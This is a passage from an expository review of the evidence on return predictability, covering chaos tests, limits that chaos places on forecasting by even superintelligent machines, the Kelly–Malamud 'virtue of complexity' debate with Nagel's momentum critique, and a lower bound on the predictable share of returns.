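| BDS | Any nonlinearity | 2 right, 3 ambiguous | 5 right |
| White | Nonlinearity in the conditional mean | 4 right, 1 wrong | 4 right, 1 wrong |
| Kaplan | Any nonlinearity | 5 right | 5 right |
| NEGM | Chaos | 5 right | 5 right |

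The scores are not directly comparable because the tests check for different properties. Only NEGM, named after the initials of its four inventors, tests for chaos. It fits a neural network to the series and calculates the Lyapunov exponent from the fitted network, which avoids mistaking random shocks for exponential growth. The Hinich test did not detect nonlinearity in the chaotic series at either length.

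NEGM's perfect score is limited evidence that it can detect chaos in economic data, because the only chaotic series in the competition had no noise, whereas any chaos in an economy would be mixed with a great deal of it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged this gap and attributed it to the computing burden, since one of the tests took months on the longer series. The chaotic series was also an odd choice. As Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues explain, r = 3.57 is so close to the point where regular cycles give way to chaos that two nearby starting values stay close for a very long time. In the longer sample, NEGM's estimate of the exponent was 0.013, about one fiftieth of the value for r = 4. The competition therefore shows that NEGM can recognize very weak chaos in clean data, but it provides little evidence about how well NEGM recognizes strong chaos in noisy data.

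Even a correct detection of chaos would not show where it came from. Chaotic weather could affect harvests and then prices in an economy whose own workings are linear, and none of the five tests could distinguish this from chaos generated by the economy itself.

### What economists found

Share prices offered better data than national statistics. In *Nonlinear Dynamics and Stock Returns* (1989), Scheinkman and LeBaron applied methods from chaos research to weekly returns on an index of US shares and found evidence of nonlinear dependence. In *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (1991), David Hsieh also rejected independence for US stock returns, but he attributed the result to changing volatility and found no evidence of chaos.

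Later results are mixed, but most are negative. *A Comprehensive Framework for Uncovering Non-Linearity and Chaos in Financial Markets* (2020) lists 22 studies of stock markets published between 1989 and 2019. Thirteen found no chaos, six reported it, and three had mixed or inconclusive results.

Several of the six positive results are weak. The list includes Scheinkman and LeBaron as evidence of chaos, but they claim only nonlinear dependence in their summary. Five years later, LeBaron wrote that tests on financial data had produced no convincing evidence of chaos. Another study estimated positive Lyapunov exponents but could not test their statistical significance. The two most recent studies used the 0–1 test, which gives a score near one for chaos and near zero for regular motion. Its inventors designed it for deterministic systems, and a purely random series also tends to score near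 one.

The evidence from currency markets looks similar. Brooks, in *Chaos in Foreign Exchange Markets*, calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent for ten daily exchange rates against the pound and found no signs of chaos, although he had earlier found strong nonlinearity in the same series. In 1998, Mikael Bask did report chaos in some exchange rates, using a test for a positive exponent that he had developed with Ramazan Gençay. But when Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues applied that test to the five series from Barnett's competition, it indicated a positive exponent in all of them, including the four that were not chaotic.

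If the nonlinearity isn't chaos, changing volatility is the most likely explanation for most of it. The *Comprehensive Framework* study tested this with about 5,400 daily returns on the Dow Jones and on the Ibex, the main Spanish index. BDS still rejected independence for both after linear patterns were removed. It no longer did after changes in volatility were removed with a GARCH model, which estimates each day's volatility from the size of recent returns. A second volatility model gave mixed results, so volatility may not explain all of the nonlinearity.

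The returns themselves may also contain a small nonlinear signal. LeBaron found that the correlation between one return and the next was higher when recent volatility was low. Forecasts that used this did slightly better out of sample, especially for weekly exchange rates. Business cycles seem to behave differently in expansions and recessions, but two early attempts to use nonlinear patterns in out-of-sample forecasts gained little.

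He also found a limited form of instability in daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange between 1962 and 1988. Over the whole period, shocks to trading volume and volatility died away. But when volume and volatility were both low, small differences in the state of the market tended to grow over the following day. The system as a whole was not chaotic, but it could still be harder to forecast at some times than at others.

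### Why chaos would be profitable

LeBaron makes an economic argument against finding chaos in market prices. To estimate a Lyapunov exponent, a researcher has to observe good forecasts getting worse as the horizon lengthens, so there must be good forecasts to begin with, and those are worth a lot of money in a market.

He illustrates this with the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar from 1974 to 1992. A trader who knew only whether the pound would rise or fall each week would have earned about 1% a week, or 68% a year with compounding. Even if every trade cost 0.5%, several times the actual cost, the trader would have made about 30% a year. But predicting the direction correctly every week would not be enough to establish that the exchange rate was chaotic, because a reliable estimate of a positive exponent would probably require even better forecasts.

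The chaos view conflicts directly with the efficient-market view, at least for chaos simple enough for a forecaster to learn, because traders would exploit the pattern until it disappeared. The argument is weaker for inflation or national output, because nobody can simply buy output when it looks too low. For those series, the main obstacle is that the records are short, noisy and probably affected by changes in the economy.

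Chaos could also be too complicated to find. If hundreds of variables interact, a researcher would need far more data to find two similar past states, and in practice nobody could tell the chaos from noise. LeBaron's argument doesn't rule this out, but chaos of this kind wouldn't improve the forecasts of someone who has only the price history.

### Using forecasts to detect chaos

Since simple chaos permits good forecasts over short horizons only, the way accuracy declines with the horizon should itself be informative. Sugihara and May (1990), in *Nonlinear forecasting as a way of distinguishing chaos from measurement error*, built a test on this idea:

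1. Split the series into an earlier part and a later part.
2. For each state in the later part, find the most similar states in the earlier part, using delay embedding.
3. Forecast one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on from what followed those earlier states.
4. Calculate the correlation between forecasts and outcomes at each horizon.

If the series is chaotic, the correlation between forecasts and actual values starts high and falls as the forecasts reach further ahead. If it is a regular cycle with measurement errors, the errors lower the correlation by about the same amount at every horizon. Sugihara and May found that the correlation fell for monthly measles cases in New York. It stayed flat for chickenpox cases, which suggests a yearly cycle plus reporting errors.

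Some kinds of noise can also pass this test for chaos. Tsonis and Elsner (1992), in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*, pointed out that forecasts also get worse with the horizon if the noise is correlated over time. They proposed looking at how the error grows, not just whether it does. In a random walk, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so if it doubles between day 1 and day 4, it doubles again by day 16. Under chaos, the error grows exponentially, so the same error would double again by day 7.

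The no-change forecast tracks the level of a share index almost perfectly one day ahead. For any random walk, the correlation between this forecast and the actual value falls steadily as the horizon lengthens, and a careless analyst could mistake that decline for a sign of chaos. Daily returns avoid this problem, but they don't show the decline either, because forecasts of them are barely accurate even one day ahead.

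### Machines that forecast chaotic systems

Neural networks have become good at forecasting systems known to be chaotic. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained one on simulated data from about 20,000 chaotic systems, and it could then forecast chaotic systems that were not in its training data, with no further training. This looks promising for markets if what appears to be noise in them is undiscovered chaos.

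But the most important difference from markets is that a rule determines every value in these simulations, so the population R² one step ahead is close to 100%, and a better model can keep approaching it. The rule also stays the same, and the researcher can generate as much data as the model needs. In a market, each day brings news that past prices don't reflect, and traders change their behaviour when they notice a pattern.

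Suppose that 1% of the variance of monthly returns came from a chaotic rule and the other 99% from unpredictable news. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would still have to estimate the current state of the chaotic part from returns in which the news is typically ten times larger. The initial error from a single month's return would already exceed any useful tolerance in the horizon formula, so the horizon would be zero. Combining many months of returns might help a little, but the R² could never exceed 1%. The weak results that Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin got with pretrained networks are consistent with this.

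### Does chaos put a ceiling on any intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a machine that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics. They argue that chaos would still make many of its predictions fail after a short time, because no measurement is perfect. Their everyday example is the weather, where detailed simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

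AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, also worked out an example with pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance d.

1. The ball hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface has turned by an angle of at least d/R.
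2. A reflection doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R.
3. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is off by at least 2Ld/R, which is five times d.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't say whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's starting position and speed much more precisely, and extra computing power doesn't help.

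This argument is convincing for pinball but harder to apply to markets. The calculation works because the rule and the smallest possible measurement error are both known, and nobody knows either for a share price. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) says that markets probably contain some chaos, but suggests that they are better modeled as anti-inductive, meaning that people look for patterns and remove them by trading.

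Heninger and Johnson note that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system even when they can no longer predict its exact path. The logistic map with r = 4, for instance, spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, whatever its starting value. In more complicated systems, the statistics may also change unpredictably. People can sometimes avoid the chaos altogether. Good pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp, where its path is predictable.

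In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that humans may be far from them. AI Impacts partly agrees, since people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. Whether this reply applies to markets depends on what causes forecasting errors. If forecasters already have the relevant facts and chaos magnifies tiny errors in them, even a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast horizon by only 6.9 Lyapunov times. If they are missing a relevant fact, such as the card-payment data in the earlier example, finding it can raise the population R² at once. The evidence for chaos in markets is too weak to show that most of the remaining errors come from chaos magnifying tiny measurement errors.

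## The case that a weak signal exists and can be learned

Many financial economists accept that returns are mostly noise but think a small part depends on things investors can observe, such as interest rates and how expensive shares are. If so, a forecaster with enough data could learn to predict some of that part. The best evidence comes from US shares, for which researchers have almost a century of monthly returns.

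### Dividend yields against the historical average

The best-known predictor is the dividend yield, a year's dividends divided by the share price. If a share that pays $4 a year falls from $100 to $80, its yield rises from 4% to 5%. Unless the company later cuts its dividend, a buyer at $80 will earn more than a buyer at $100. For the market as a whole, high yields should therefore tend to come before high returns.

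In the late 1980s John Campbell, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that the dividend yield, the short-term interest rate and the gaps between bond yields predicted excess returns. But Guo (2006) recounts in *On the Out-of-Sample Predictability of Stock Market Returns* that other economists then tested these variables out of sample and found negligible forecasting power.

Guo thought they had left out something important. He used a ratio that compares households' spending with their wealth and wages, on the theory that people spend more when they expect high returns. In-sample, the R² for quarterly returns was about 8% with this ratio alone, about 1% with recent market volatility alone, and almost 15% with both. High values of either variable came before high returns, but the two tended to move in opposite directions, so leaving either one out hid part of the other's effect.

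From 1968 to 2002, the pair had an out-of-sample R² of 11.9% against a constant forecast. But Guo calculated the ratio using a long-run relationship between spending, wealth and wages that he had estimated from the whole period, including years after the forecast date. When he used only data available at the time, the R² fell to 0.04%. He suggests that investors may have known the relationship more accurately than he could estimate it from the early data, but a forecaster using his method in real time would have gained almost nothing.

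In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal applied the same tests to most of the popular predictors of the equity premium, the excess return on the stock market. In rolling tests, most of the predictors forecast less accurately than the historical average. Welch and Goyal concluded that regressions on these predictors were unstable and would not have helped an investor decide when to hold shares.

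Estimation error can produce this result even when a signal exists. Suppose a predictor has a population R² of 0.5% and a researcher has 20 years of monthly data. The error in the estimated slope adds about 1/240 of the variance of returns, or 0.4%, to the expected squared forecast error, so the expected out-of-sample R² is only about 0.1%. In a regression with 15 predictors, the errors in the 15 estimated slopes together add more than 6%.

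John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008) that no sensible investor would use such regressions without checking them against basic economics. They imposed two restrictions:

- If the estimated slope has the wrong sign, for example if it implies that high dividend yields lead to low returns, set it to zero.
- If the forecast of the equity premium is negative, replace it with zero, because investors would not hold risky shares that they expected to do worse than government bills.

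With these restrictions, many of the same predictors beat the historical average, although the monthly out-of-sample R² was well below 1%. Campbell and Thompson argued that an R² this small can be valuable to an investor.

The previous example shows why the first restriction helps. With a population R² of 0.5% and 240 months of data, the estimated slope has the wrong sign about 14% of the time by chance. If the theory is right about the sign, the restriction removes only these errors. It cannot create a signal, so the improvement is some evidence that one was there. Such a signal is also compatible with an efficient market, since dividend yields may be high when investors demand a larger reward for risk.

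### Thousands of shares instead of one index

An index provides only one return a month, while individual shares together provide thousands. For *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu therefore collected monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016, along with 94 characteristics of each share, such as the company's size, its valuation and its recent returns. They also multiplied each characteristic by eight measures of the state of the market, so that its effect could change over time, and added indicators for 74 industries, which brought the total to 920 predictors.

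The study fitted its models to the first 18 years of data, used the next 12 years to choose settings such as how strongly to penalize large coefficients, and tested the forecasts on the last 30 years. The models were refitted each year with the latest data.

| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, all 920 predictors | −3.46% |
| Ordinary regression, three predictors (size, valuation, past return) | 0.16% |
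| Penalized linear regression (elastic net) | 0.11% |
| Regression on a few combinations of the predictors | 0.26–0.27% |
| Averages or sums of many decision trees | 0.33–0.34% |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |

The benchmark here is a forecast of zero, which is harder to beat than the historical average for single shares. Gu and his coauthors report that using the historical average instead would have raised every R² by about three percentage points.

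Trees and neural networks can represent interactions, such as a past return that matters more for small companies than for large ones. This probably explains most of their advantage over the linear models. All the best models relied mainly on recent price movements, trading conditions and volatility. An R² of 0.40% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06 between forecasts and outcomes, but it was measured over 30 years and thousands of shares, so it is some of the best evidence that a weak signal exists.

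These models were small by current standards. Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, says the neural networks had a little over 30,000 parameters and describes later work with his colleagues. In one project, they used data on US shares from 1963 to 2021 and turned 130 company characteristics into thousands of nonlinear combinations, each of which defined a portfolio. As they added more of these portfolios, the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of the best mix rose. In another project, they used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models.

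### More parameters than observations

Statisticians traditionally advise using as few parameters as possible, especially when data are noisy. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024) argues that forecasters should instead use the largest model they can compute, even if it has many more parameters than there are observations.

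They tested this on the problem that had defeated Welch and Goyal, forecasting the monthly return on the whole US stock market. They used data from 1926 to 2020 and 15 predictors, namely 14 of Welch and Goyal's variables and the previous month's market return. The method has five steps:

1. Draw 15 random numbers, use them as weights to add up the 15 predictors, and take the sine and cosine of the result. This gives two new variables, which machine-learning researchers call random Fourier features.
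2. Repeat this up to 6,000 times, which gives up to 12,000 features.
3. Regress the last 12 months of returns on the features.
4. Use the fitted coefficients to forecast next month's return.
5. Invest an amount proportional to the forecast, then move forward a month and fit the regression again.

The random features let a linear regression approximate almost any smooth curve, so the forecaster does not have to guess the form of the relationship. But with 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly. Kelly and colleagues choose among them with ridge regression, which minimizes

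average squared error + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

The penalty z pulls the coefficients towards zero. As z approaches zero, the method becomes "ridgeless" regression, which picks the smallest coefficients that fit the past data exactly.

A small example shows why this need not be a disaster. Suppose the only past month had a return of 2%, and every feature equaled 1 that month. With two features, coefficients of 5 and −3 would fit, but the smallest coefficients that fit are 1 and 1. With 100 features, the smallest are 0.02 each. Suppose each feature is then independently equally likely to be 1 or −1 next month. The forecast using the smallest coefficients has a standard deviation of 1.4% with two features but only 0.2% with 100. With more features, the model still fits the past perfectly, but its forecast tends to be closer to zero when the features differ from those in the past month.

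Forecasts tend to be worst when the number of parameters is close to the number of observations, because only one set of coefficients then fits the data, and those coefficients are usually extreme. As the number of parameters grows beyond that point, forecasts start to improve again, a pattern known as double descent. Kelly and colleagues prove that if the true relationship is more complicated than the forecaster's model, and the penalty is well chosen, larger models have higher expected Sharpe ratios. Kelly adds that the original variables still have to be plausible predictors.

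The table compares their model with ordinary linear regressions on the same 15 predictors. The information ratio is the average return that holding the market does not explain, divided by the standard deviation of that unexplained return. Both ratios are annual.

| Training window | Model | Out-of-sample R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Linear, ridgeless | below −100% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
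| 12 months | Linear, heavy penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 months | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 months | Linear, heavy penalty | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 months | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 months | Linear, heavy penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 months | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Most of the improvement in the Sharpe ratio comes from the penalty. With a 12-month window, a heavily penalized linear model did about as well as the model with 12,000 features, although the linear model's worst monthly loss was twice as large. The large model had a clearer advantage in R² and, with longer windows, in the information ratio.

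Kelly and colleagues also argue that a negative R² does not make a forecast worthless. For the index from the first section, with its population R² of 1%, a forecaster who knows the signal but multiplies it by five will have an out-of-sample R² of −15%, because the forecasts are far too large. But their correlation with returns is unchanged, and an investor who divides every position by five still has a good strategy. Welch and Goyal judged their models by R², so they could have missed a signal of this kind.

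The large model's positions also looked sensible. It rarely bet against the market, and it cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Kelly describes other work in which he and his coauthors found that Sharpe ratios also rose with model size for foreign shares, bonds, commodities and currencies.

The 12-month window is the most surprising part of the result because the dividend yield barely changes in a year, so 12 months of data should reveal almost nothing about its effect on returns. More data should help if the relationship is stable, yet the large model's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.47 to 0.41 as the window grew to ten years. Lazarus (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, a conference discussion of an early draft, praised the theory but noticed this weakness. He thought the relationship between predictors and returns might change too quickly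 for long windows to work.

### Nagel's explanation

Stefan Nagel's *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (June 2025) offers a simpler explanation. Nagel argues that with such short windows the model learns almost nothing from the data and instead follows a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen. His argument starts from the ridgeless regression.

**The forecast is a weighted sum of past returns.** When there are more features than observations, the formula for the forecast can be rearranged into

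forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

where r₁ is the latest monthly return and r₁₂ the oldest in the window. The weights depend only on the features, and the returns themselves play no part in setting them.

**The weights measure similarity.** A past month gets a large weight if its predictors resembled today's. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is approximately

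similarity = e^(−2d²)

where d² is the sum of the squared differences between their 15 predictors.

**Recent months are the most similar.** If each predictor typically moves by 0.1 standard deviations a month in a random direction, d² is about 0.15 for last month and 0.9 for six months ago, which gives similarities of 0.74 and 0.17. The final weights also account for how similar the past months are to each other. When Nagel calculated these weights from actual data, the latest return had the largest average weight. Recent gains therefore tend to produce a positive forecast.

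**Turbulence reduces the weights.** If each predictor moves by 0.2 standard deviations a month instead, the similarity to last month falls from 0.74 to 0.30. All the weights tend to shrink, which reduces the investment. This would explain why the strategy sold shares before recessions, even if it could not foresee them.

The same formula would be useful with decades of data, because it would search for distant periods when valuations and interest rates resembled today's and base the forecast on the returns that followed. It can't do this with a 12-month window, which contains no distant periods.

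To check the argument, Nagel wrote down a rule with no features and no regression:

position = 0.05 × (1/σ²) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂)/78

Here σ² is the average variance of the predictors over the last 12 months. The rule takes positions similar to the large model's and had a higher information ratio, 0.39 against 0.26. Once Nagel accounted for the rule's returns, the large model's information ratio dropped to 0.10, which is not statistically significant. After adjusting for the market's own return, nearly all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

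### Two tests of whether the model learns

Nagel then changed the data to test whether the model's strategy would change too. In his first test, he added an artificial component to market returns that made gains tend to reverse, so that momentum lost money. A model that learned from returns should have stopped following momentum or switched to betting on reversals. The large model continued to follow momentum and lost money.

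In the second test he kept the real returns but scrambled the predictors. He modelled each predictor as a slowly changing series with monthly shocks, then flipped the sign of each shock at random. A rise in interest rates might become a fall of the same size on the same date. This removed most of the predictors' information about future returns but preserved how slowly they moved and when they were volatile. The large model did almost as well as before.

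| Annual information ratio | 12,000 features | Nagel's simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Artificial returns that reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The first test is weaker than it looks. The shocks in the artificial component have a standard deviation of 10% a month, roughly double that of the market, so Nagel made the returns much noisier as well as changing their pattern. The large model's losses also fall just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Nagel's best point is that a model that failed to learn should have earned about nothing, but this model's positions were in the wrong direction.

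The second test is more convincing because it uses real returns. Nagel acknowledges that it leaves one loophole, because the scrambled predictors still show when the economy was turbulent, and a model could in principle learn how turbulence affects returns. But it would be a strange coincidence if nearly all the useful information in 15 economic variables were about turbulence.

He also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 months. From twelve returns, it can learn at most 12 combinations of the coefficients, however many coefficients there are. If the true signal depends equally on 12,000 independent predictors, the model can learn on average a thousandth of it. With realistic noise, the best annual Sharpe ratio from such a regression is about 0.02. Even without noise, it would be about 0.10, while Kelly and colleagues found information ratios of around 0.3.

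Nagel's calculation assumes independent predictors, but the 12,000 features all come from the same 15 variables, so they overlap heavily and the model is less complicated than its parameter count suggests. With 1,200 independent predictors, Nagel's limit for returns without noise rises to roughly the level that Kelly and colleagues observed. But actual returns are nearly all noise, so by this calculation, the strategy's profits are still very unlikely to have come from learning.

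### Other objections

Nagel was not alone in challenging the original result. In the August newspaper column *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, Brown (2025) mentions at least six papers that challenged it.

Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios. Because the features are random, Kelly and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times and averaged the resulting Sharpe ratios, but that average is not the Sharpe ratio of any strategy. When Daniel Buncic instead averaged the forecasts across runs before measuring performance, the advantage of larger models disappeared. He also questioned leaving out a constant term. Without one, the forecast must be zero when all the features are zero. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) report in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* that adding a constant makes performance get worse, rather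 than better, as the model grows.

Álvaro Cartea, Qi Jin and Yuantao Shi pointed out that economists measure predictors with error. Adding features can then add noise as well as signal, and larger models do worse once the error exceeds some level.

Elmore and Strauss (2025) studied the version with a heavy penalty and found that its forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the previous 12 months. Nagel had focused on the version with almost no penalty, so together the two papers connect both ends of the penalty range to recent past returns.

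Coqueret and Laguerre tested how much the results depended on the period, using 15-year spans because an ordinary investor might hold shares for that long. The strategy returned an average of about 4% a month over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. These figures include what the strategy earned from a rising market, so they don't contradict Nagel's finding that the gains beyond the market's own return came mostly before the 1970s. A larger bandwidth, a setting that controls the model's complexity, gave steadier results but pushed the average return towards zero.

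### Kelly and Malamud's reply

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity, its number of parameters, from its effective complexity, and defend the idea that large models can learn from small samples. In *Virtue of Complexity*, a seminar presentation in Korean, 양 (2025) explains how the first version of their reply answered each critic.

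They gave Buncic three answers. First, they had left out the constant to stop the model from picking up the well-known momentum effect. When they included it, the forecasts resembled a momentum strategy. Second, averaging the forecasts of 1,000 small models in effect produces one large model, so Buncic's "simple" forecasts were not simple. Third, the small models had high Sharpe ratios but did much worse on other measures, including the information ratio.

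The second answer is a good one, because a small model with two random features is very different from the average of 1,000 such models, which uses 2,000 features. Kelly and Malamud now treat this as a separate finding and call it the virtue of ensemble complexity. The first answer is less persuasive. A constant fitted to 12 months of returns would introduce momentum, but if Nagel is right, the model follows momentum even without a constant.

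They replied to Cartea and his coauthors that the theory of measurement error is a special case of their own theory, and that any model breaks down with enough added noise. They also noted that larger models perform better on the real data, which already include any errors in the predictors. This answers the claim that measurement error must ruin large models, but it does not show that the improvement comes from learning.

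Their reply to Nagel had three parts as well:

- **Fake predictors.** They generated artificial predictors that moved as slowly as the real ones and had the same correlations with each other, but no connection to returns. The large model's forecasting power vanished. If slow-moving predictors were enough to produce a profitable momentum strategy, it should have survived.
- **Changed returns.** Nagel's first test altered the returns but not the economic predictors. It is no surprise, they argued, that a model cannot find a relationship between the predictors and a target that someone has changed artificially.
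- **Distillation.** Machine-learning researchers often train a small model to copy a large one, which they call distillation. Kelly and Malamud regard Nagel's simple rule as a copy of this kind. That someone can summarize what a large model does after the event doesn't mean the large model was unnecessary.

Nagel answers the argument about fake predictors in a later version of his paper, from August 2025. Kelly and Malamud drew the artificial shocks with constant volatility, so their fake predictors were never unusually calm or turbulent. This removed the volatility timing, which is half of the strategy Nagel describes. His own scrambled predictors keep the turbulent periods, and the strategy remains profitable with them. The two results are therefore compatible, and both fit his explanation.

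He notes of the changed returns that last month's market return is one of the 15 predictors, so the model had information about reversals. But Nagel derived the momentum pattern from the regression formula and the slow movement of the predictors, and the pattern appears whether or not momentum is profitable. The distillation argument would be stronger if the large model had instead learned its rule from the data.

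### What remains of each side's case

Nagel's explanation of the results for 12-month windows is more convincing because it accounts for the positions, the profits, the retreat before recessions and the success of the scrambled predictors. Longer windows don't support the market-timing result either. When he repeated the ridgeless regression with five and ten years of data, the information ratio was about 0.16 both times and not statistically significant, and his simple rule again explained most of it.

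A forecaster who leaves out relevant variables or assumes a straight-line relationship may miss part of the signal, and Nagel expects a large model with a suitable penalty to do better in many cases. He objects that no method can extract much from a handful of observations, and that even several decades of monthly data provide few observations compared with the number of relationships a forecaster might consider. This objection does not affect the mathematics of double descent.

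The evidence from individual shares is stronger. Averaging returns across thousands of companies each month can remove much of the noise specific to any one of them. Nagel examined portfolios that Kelly and his colleagues built from thousands of combinations of company characteristics. He thinks that with 12 months of data, this method too may produce mostly momentum. With 360 months, however, the Sharpe ratio was substantially higher, which he takes as a sign that the model had found meaningful patterns. Longer windows had made the results worse for the market index.

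Nagel's own rule is also modest evidence for a signal. It used only past data at each date, and its profits beyond those of the market were statistically significant over the full period. But he designed it in 2025 to imitate a strategy he already knew had been profitable, so the usual significance test is too generous. An investor who started using it in the 1970s would have gained little.

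## Whether low measured accuracy means low predictability

The best neural network that Gu, Kelly and Xiu trained on US shares had an out-of-sample R² of 0.40%. This figure measures only the signal the network learned, and the full signal may be larger. A low score can mean that there is little to predict, but it can also result from estimating too much from too few months of data.

### Estimation error and noise

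Write f̂ for a model's forecast. Its expected squared error on new data has two parts:

E[(y − f̂)²] = E[(f − f̂)²] + Var(ε)

The term E[(f − f̂)²] is the estimation error, the average squared gap between the true signal and the forecast. More data or a better model can reduce this error but cannot reduce the noise.

A researcher observes a model's total squared error, but not how much of it comes from noise and how much from estimation error. The monthly returns of the index in the earlier examples have a variance of 16, so a model with an average squared error of 16 has an R² of zero. All of that error could be noise, in which case there is no signal. It could also consist of 12.8 from noise and 3.2 from estimation error, in which case a signal with a population R² of 20% exists and the model failed to learn it.

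### A lower bound on the signal

Chen and colleagues found a way to put a minimum on the estimation error, and therefore a maximum on the noise. Their method applies to models whose forecast is a weighted sum of past values,

f̂ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_T y_T

where the weights depend only on the predictors. Ordinary regression and ridge regression with a fixed penalty both work this way, and so, approximately, do very wide neural networks. The argument has five steps:

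1. Each past value is signal plus noise, so the forecast includes w₁ε₁ + … + w_Tε_T. This part is left over from past noise and has no connection to the future.
2. If the noise is independent from month to month and always has the same variance, this part has a variance of Var(ε) × (w₁² + … + w_T²). Let L be the average of the sum of squared weights over the test months.
3. The estimation error is then at least L × Var(ε). The model may also miss some of the signal, but that can only add to the error.
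4. The total squared error is therefore at least (1 + L) × Var(ε).
5. Dividing by Var(y) gives 1 − out-of-sample R² ≥ (1 + L)(1 − population R²).

Rearranging the last line gives the limits-to-learning bound:

population R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L)/(1 + L)

Here the benchmark for the out-of-sample R² is a forecast of zero, and the result holds for large samples.

Calculating L requires no returns. A forecast equal to the average of the last 12 months gives each month a weight of 1/12, so L is 12 × (1/12)², or about 0.08. For an ordinary regression with P unrelated predictors and T months, L is roughly P/(T − P), so the earlier regression of 120 monthly returns on 24 columns of random numbers has an L of about 0.25.

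L rises with the number of parameters per observation because a model with more coefficients can fit past noise more closely, which takes larger weights. L becomes very large as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations. When there are more parameters than observations, L can stay large under a light penalty, although it may fall again for the same reason that forecasts improve in double descent. A heavy penalty shrinks both the weights and L towards zero.

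If there is no signal, the forecast consists only of past noise. Its squared error averages exactly (1 + L) × Var(ε), the expected out-of-sample R² is −L, and the bound is zero. The bound therefore depends on how far a model's measured R² exceeds the −L expected on pure noise. For example, a model with an L of 0.4 has an expected R² of −40% on pure noise. If its measured R² is −10%, the bound is (−0.1 + 0.4)/1.4, so the population R² is at least 21%, even though the model was less accurate than a forecast of zero.

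### What the bound implies for US data

Chen and his coauthors applied the bound to the monthly data that Welch and Goyal used. They trained ridge regressions on 1933–1989 and tested them on 1990–2024, with up to 20,000 random features. They made the features with either tanh, which levels off for large inputs, or ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises without limit for positive ones. Before forecasting, they divided each series by its recent volatility and removed whatever its own previous value could predict.

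The table compares their 95% lower bounds with the best score that any of their models achieved.

| Series | Bound, tanh | Bound, ReLU | Best out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market excess return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Yield gap between riskier and safer company bonds | 27% | 4% | 14% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
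| Gap between long-term and short-term interest rates | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues summarize the market result as a population R² of at least 20%, compared with 1–2% for the best models. In slides from May 2026, they report updated bounds of 6% and 20% for the market, and a best score of 3%. They think that market returns may be highly predictable from these variables, but that the relationship is too complicated to learn from the available data.

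The paper cites a correlation of 0.80 between the tanh bounds and the best scores across the 14 series as evidence that the bounds are informative. Without one series, dividends relative to earnings, the correlation in the published figures is only about 0.3. The Treasury bill rate is better evidence, since a model that selected its features before fitting reached the 10% that the bound implied. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates shows that a bound of zero doesn't rule out a signal.

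### Noise that changes over time

The derivation assumes that noise has the same variance in every month, but market volatility comes in clusters. Suppose there is no signal, and that the noise in the training months, weighted as the model weights them, has k times the variance of the noise in the test months. The expected out-of-sample R² is then −kL instead of −L, and the bound becomes

(1 − k) × L/(1 + L)

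With L = 5 and k = 0.8, it is 17%. A 20% difference in variance between the two periods could therefore produce most of the market result from pure noise. If the training months were noisier than the test months, the bound would instead be too low.

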